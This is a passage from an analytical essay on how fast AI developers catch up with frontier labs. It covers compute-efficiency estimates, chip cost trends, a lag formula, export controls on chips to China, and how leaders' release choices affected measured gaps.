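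After 2019, when the transformer was already standard, better data probably mattered more than better model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found that replacing a 2019 dataset with one from 2025 improved small models more than replacing GPT-2's design with a recent one. The older dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. To build newer datasets, developers search the whole web and train a classifier to pick out the text that improves a model most. Many of these datasets are public, so followers can use them too.

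The rate that matters most to a follower is how fast the training compute needed for an ability falls after someone first demonstrates it. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, measured how quickly the smallest training run that reached each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shrank. Between 2023 and 2025, the median fall was 16-fold a year and the weighted average was 57-fold. Scher notes that catching up might be faster than progress at the frontier, since followers can train on the leader's outputs and already know that the goal is possible. However, extra compute may bring rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier, which would make better algorithms especially valuable there.

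The rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, which one commenter took to mean that the method is unreliable. Newer models are also more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a sixfold fall per year. Their estimates ranged from no fall to a 50-fold fall, depending mainly on which family of Llama models they used to isolate the effect of compute.

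| Basis of the estimate | Fall in compute per year | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 |
| Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 |
| 38 benchmarks combined | 6-fold | 4.6 |
| Smallest run to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 57-fold | 2–3 |
| Best guess in Epoch AI's survey of the estimates | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3.6 (2 to 12) |

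*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) found that estimates of efficiency progress still differed by a factor of ten.

Chips have improved more slowly, but their progress is easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives an improvement of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent, so the price of an operation halves about every 21 months. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Together with the 8.4-month halving time for algorithms and data, this means the total cost halves about every 6 months.

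### A formula for the lag

Suppose the cost of a given ability halves every $h$ months, and a follower has to wait until it can afford the leader's model. Then

$$\text{lag} \approx h \times \log_2 \frac{\text{leader's cost}}{\text{follower's budget}}.$$

A follower with an eighth of the money waits for three halvings. For GPT-3 and OPT-175B, Cottier's cost estimates are $12 million and $1.7 million, a ratio of 7.1, or 2.8 halvings. Rounding the lag up to 24 months gives

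$$h \approx \frac{24}{\log_2 7.1} \approx 8.5 \text{ months}.$$

The match with the 8.4 months for algorithmic progress is a coincidence. Meta used almost the same recipe as OpenAI, and most of its saving came from faster chips and better use of them. The cost estimates are also uncertain enough that the halving time could be anywhere from about 5 to 21 months.

Other pairs of models give different values for $h$. Some compare dollars and others only compute.

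| Pair | What fell | Factor | Months | Implied $h$ in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and OPT-175B | dollars | 7.1 | 24 | 8.5 |
| GPT-3 and LLaMA-13B | compute | 4.0 | 33 | 16 |
| GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 | compute | 6 | 21 | 8.3 |
| Stable Diffusion and MosaicML's copy | dollars | 6 to 13 | about 8 | 2–3 |

LLaMA-13B and DeepSeek-V3 were better than the models they are paired with, so the halving time for equal ability was shorter than the table shows. MosaicML's figure is very low because the company was fixing inefficiencies in its first run, and nobody can repeat such savings every few months.

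The formula fails for GPT-4's main rivals. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 1.8 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, so the logarithm is negative when compute replaces cost in the formula. The predicted lag is about minus 7 months, but the actual lag was 16 months. For Gemini Ultra, the predicted lag is about minus 11 months and the actual lag was 9 months.

Comparing costs in dollars gives a more realistic estimate of the lag. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million. Llama 3.1's final run would have cost about $53 million at $2 per chip-hour, which gives a lag of 8 months, half the real one.

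The formula gives only the earliest date at which a follower could afford to match the leader. A rich company has usually passed that date before it decides to act. A better version is therefore

$$\text{lag} \approx \max\left(h \log_2 \frac{\text{leader's cost}}{\text{follower's budget}},\ \text{time to decide} + \text{time to build}\right).$$

The first term applied to EleutherAI, which wanted to copy GPT-3 but couldn't pay for the compute. The second applied to Google and Meta. It applied even to OPT-175B, because Meta chose to spend $1.7 million and could have paid $12 million in 2020. OPT-175B can therefore be used to estimate $h$ but not to test the formula.

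### Why cheaper training can leave the gap open

Pilz and colleagues explain why cheaper training does not necessarily bring followers closer to the leader. A gain in efficiency has an *access effect*, which lets more developers reach a given ability, and a *performance effect*, which lets every developer, the leader as much as any other, get more from the same budget.

They illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, all with fixed budgets. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches a new ability first, followed by the company and then the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to abilities the other two cannot afford.

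A simple calculation makes the point more precise. Suppose a model's score rises by 2 points whenever its developer doubles the compute or halves the amount needed, and the leader always spends ten times as much as the follower. The gap in score is then

$$2 \times \log_2 10 \approx 6.6 \text{ points},$$

whatever the halving time. The lag does depend on it. With a halving time of 8.4 months, the follower is 28 months behind, and with 4.2 months it is only 14 months behind. Faster progress in efficiency therefore shortens the lag but leaves the gap in score unchanged. The shorter lags since 2024 may partly reflect this, rather than any improvement in the followers' relative position.

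If the leader also raises its spending faster than the follower, the gap grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. In this example, a follower with a fixed budget would fall another 4.6 points behind each year.

An important exception is a test or task with a ceiling, where the leader stops gaining from efficiency while followers continue to. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and further progress hardly matters. GSM8K and MMLU were nearing a similar state by 2024, when the leading models scored around 90 percent or above, so followers would have closed the gap on those tests even without getting any closer on harder work.

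### Published methods, proof and people

The value of a published method varies widely. Ho and colleagues calculate that the Chinchilla rule cut the compute needed at the scale of the leading models by a factor of two to four. At the average rate of progress they estimate, that saving equals 8 to 17 months of progress. Cottier estimated that knowing GPT-3's training settings saved a follower about 8 percent of its compute, or one month of progress by the same conversion. In image generation, one published technique, classifier-free guidance, almost halved latent diffusion's FID.

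Companies' secrets matter too, though apparently less at the frontier than below it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They used a regression to divide each model's MMLU-Pro score into parts due to compute, the release period, the developer and the individual model. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The developer mattered more for small models, where Microsoft got as much performance from one unit of compute as small developers got from 60 units.

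Microsoft's advantage may be smaller than it appears. Its small Phi models were among those that did worse on new arithmetic problems than on the public GSM8K benchmark, so Microsoft may have been unusually good at preparing models for tests. Mertens and colleagues also found that models from the same developer could differ 41-fold in efficiency after allowing for release date. If a company can't consistently reproduce its own best results, an outsider who learns its methods may not be able to either.

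Proof that something works can matter as much as the method. Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 brought forward similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months. More recently, DeepSeek matched several of the scores of OpenAI's o1-preview within 4.3 months, even though OpenAI did not publish how it had trained the model. But DeepSeek also had related research to draw on. SemiAnalysis notes that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computation when they answer.

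Know-how also spread through employees who changed companies. Pilz and colleagues write that by 2023 the leading developers published so little that this was the main way gains in efficiency spread. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is the clearest case. Its founders included Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two authors listed on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the first two listed on the scaling-laws paper. Anthropic therefore knew how to build GPT-3 from the start, but it still needed three years to take first place with Claude 3 Opus.

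Mistral AI was faster, but its task was easier. Its founders, who had worked on Chinchilla and LLaMA, started the company in April 2023 and released Mistral 7B that September. Without their experience, five months would have been very little time to hire a team, prepare the data and train a competitive model.

Experienced founders didn't guarantee success, however. Inflection AI had $1.3 billion and a DeepMind co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, as chief executive, but its November 2023 model was still almost seven points behind GPT-4 on MMLU. Staff moving between companies can explain how a new company reaches the level of its founders' last employer, but explains less about how the company gets past that level.

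Many Chinese laboratories deliberately build on each other's published models, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), whereas people in Silicon Valley trade technical secrets with friends after work. Lambert thinks the Chinese practice helps good ideas become standard faster.

### Chips and the export controls

If compute explains most of the performance of the best models, cutting off a follower's supply of chips should slow it down. The United States has tried this with China.

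On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections that it could still sell there. On 17 October 2023 the department dropped the connection-speed test and restricted the A800 and H800 as well.

Chinese developers still made rapid progress. In late 2023, 01.AI and Alibaba released models that rivalled GPT-3.5 on exams. DeepSeek then reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, an eighth as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3.1, and the result was better than GPT-4. By the end of 2026, Chinese developers led in open-weight models and were about three months behind the best closed ones.

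The controls may still have had an effect despite these results. Chinese companies kept the H800s they had bought before the second round of rules, so V3 is weak evidence of how they would have managed without those chips. Companies could also rent chips in other countries. Nobody knows how close Chinese developers would have come with unrestricted access. They might have caught up, or they might have put less effort into efficiency.

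The effect of a chip shortage on the lag should in any case be smaller than it sounds, because scores rise only with the logarithm of compute. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, ten times as much compute raises a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a growth in compute of about fivefold a year and a gain in algorithmic efficiency of two- to sixfold. Together, these multiply the leader's effective compute by 10 to 30 each year. If a follower grows at the same rate but always has a tenth of the leader's compute, its lag is

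$$12 \times \frac{\log 10}{\log 10} = 12 \text{ months} \quad\text{or}\quad 12 \times \frac{\log 10}{\log 30} \approx 8 \text{ months}.$$

Lambert wonders whether this logarithmic relationship explains why open-weight models stay only about six months behind, despite the leaders' greater resources. By the calculation above, a six-month lag implies that the leaders have only about three to five times as much compute. If their real advantage is larger, something else must be helping the followers keep up, and he thinks a large part of that help comes from constant distillation from the best closed models. He expects distillation to help less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

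### What the leaders did

OpenAI affected the measured lags by what it published, when it released its models and what it chose to work on.

Secrecy seems to have had the weakest effect. OpenAI published GPT-3's design and settings but withheld GPT-4's, yet Google announced a match for GPT-4 in half the time DeepMind had taken to publish one for GPT-3. Google was much more alarmed in 2023 and had merged its laboratories, so secrecy may still have slowed it down. The comparison shows only that secrecy didn't slow Google enough to outweigh those changes.

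Delaying a model's release can lengthen or shorten the lag before competitors catch up. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for 218 days after training it, and companies that began to respond only after seeing the model lost those seven months without knowing it. For a company already building a rival, the delay shortened the lag between releases. In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier judged that the delays in publishing GPT-3 and Gopher probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

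OpenAI's choice to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter had a larger effect on the gap in score. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, scores 1.77. The best models gained about 0.55 a year over the whole period the paper covers, so OpenAI's non-reasoning models improved at roughly a quarter of the usual speed.

If OpenAI had kept improving at the average rate, its best model would have scored about 2.15 by March 2024. Claude 3 Opus, at 1.67, would have been 0.48 behind, or more than ten months of progress at that rate, instead of taking first place. The average includes the later jump from reasoning models, so this estimate probably overstates what OpenAI could have achieved in 2023. The estimate also depends on the assumption that OpenAI chose to slow down, but a stronger non-reasoning model might have been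 hard to build.

The same choice narrowed the score gap and shortened the backward-looking lag, but it presumably did not change the forward-looking lag behind the original GPT-4.

Leaders have since released models more often. According to SemiAnalysis, the average time between major releases fell from 213 days in the years of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 120 days in the next period, and then to 51 days. Frequent releases make lags look shorter, because a follower's score is more likely to fall just above a recent model's.

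### The causes ranked

No single ranking fits all the cases, because the followers lacked different things.

| Type of gap | Most important cause | Next | Less important |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group copying a large model | cost of compute | expertise | published settings |
| A rich company matching an existing model | when it decided to build one | time to gather chips, data and staff | price of compute |
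| Imitating a style or a narrow skill | weights and outputs to copy | quality of the starting model | the follower's own compute |
| Following an image request | better captions and text encoders | size of the model | matching the leader's budget |
| Gap in score to the newest leader | how fast the leader is improving | the follower's share of compute | falling costs that benefit everyone |

The first and third rows have the best evidence. EleutherAI's shortage of chips is well documented, and the experiments with imitation training varied one factor at a time. OpenAI also ran a controlled test of the captions used to train DALL-E 3, but it did not separate their effect on DALL-E 3 from that of its other improvements.

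The second row is less certain. Google, Anthropic and Meta all took nine to sixteen months to match GPT-4, and the delay could have come from starting late, from the difficulty of building such a large model or from OpenAI's secrecy. Any of these would have led to much the same dates. Meta's case favours a late start, since the company was still collecting text more than nine months after GPT-4 came out. But Meta may also have been waiting for chips, since the H100s it used were in short supply in 2023.

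Anthropic's case is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Its founders had built GPT-3, it had raised a great deal of money from investors, and the leader, OpenAI, had almost stopped improving. Any one of these might have been enough for Anthropic to catch up with OpenAI in March 2024, or it might have needed all three.

The shorter lags after 2024 have even more possible causes. Reasoning models gave followers more useful outputs to copy, public datasets improved, Chinese laboratories shared their methods, and the compute needed for a given score kept falling. DeepSeek benefited from all of these. If American agencies are right that it trained V3 on American models' outputs, then part of the sixfold reduction in compute from GPT-4 came from copying, and estimates of algorithmic progress that include such models also include the effect of copying.
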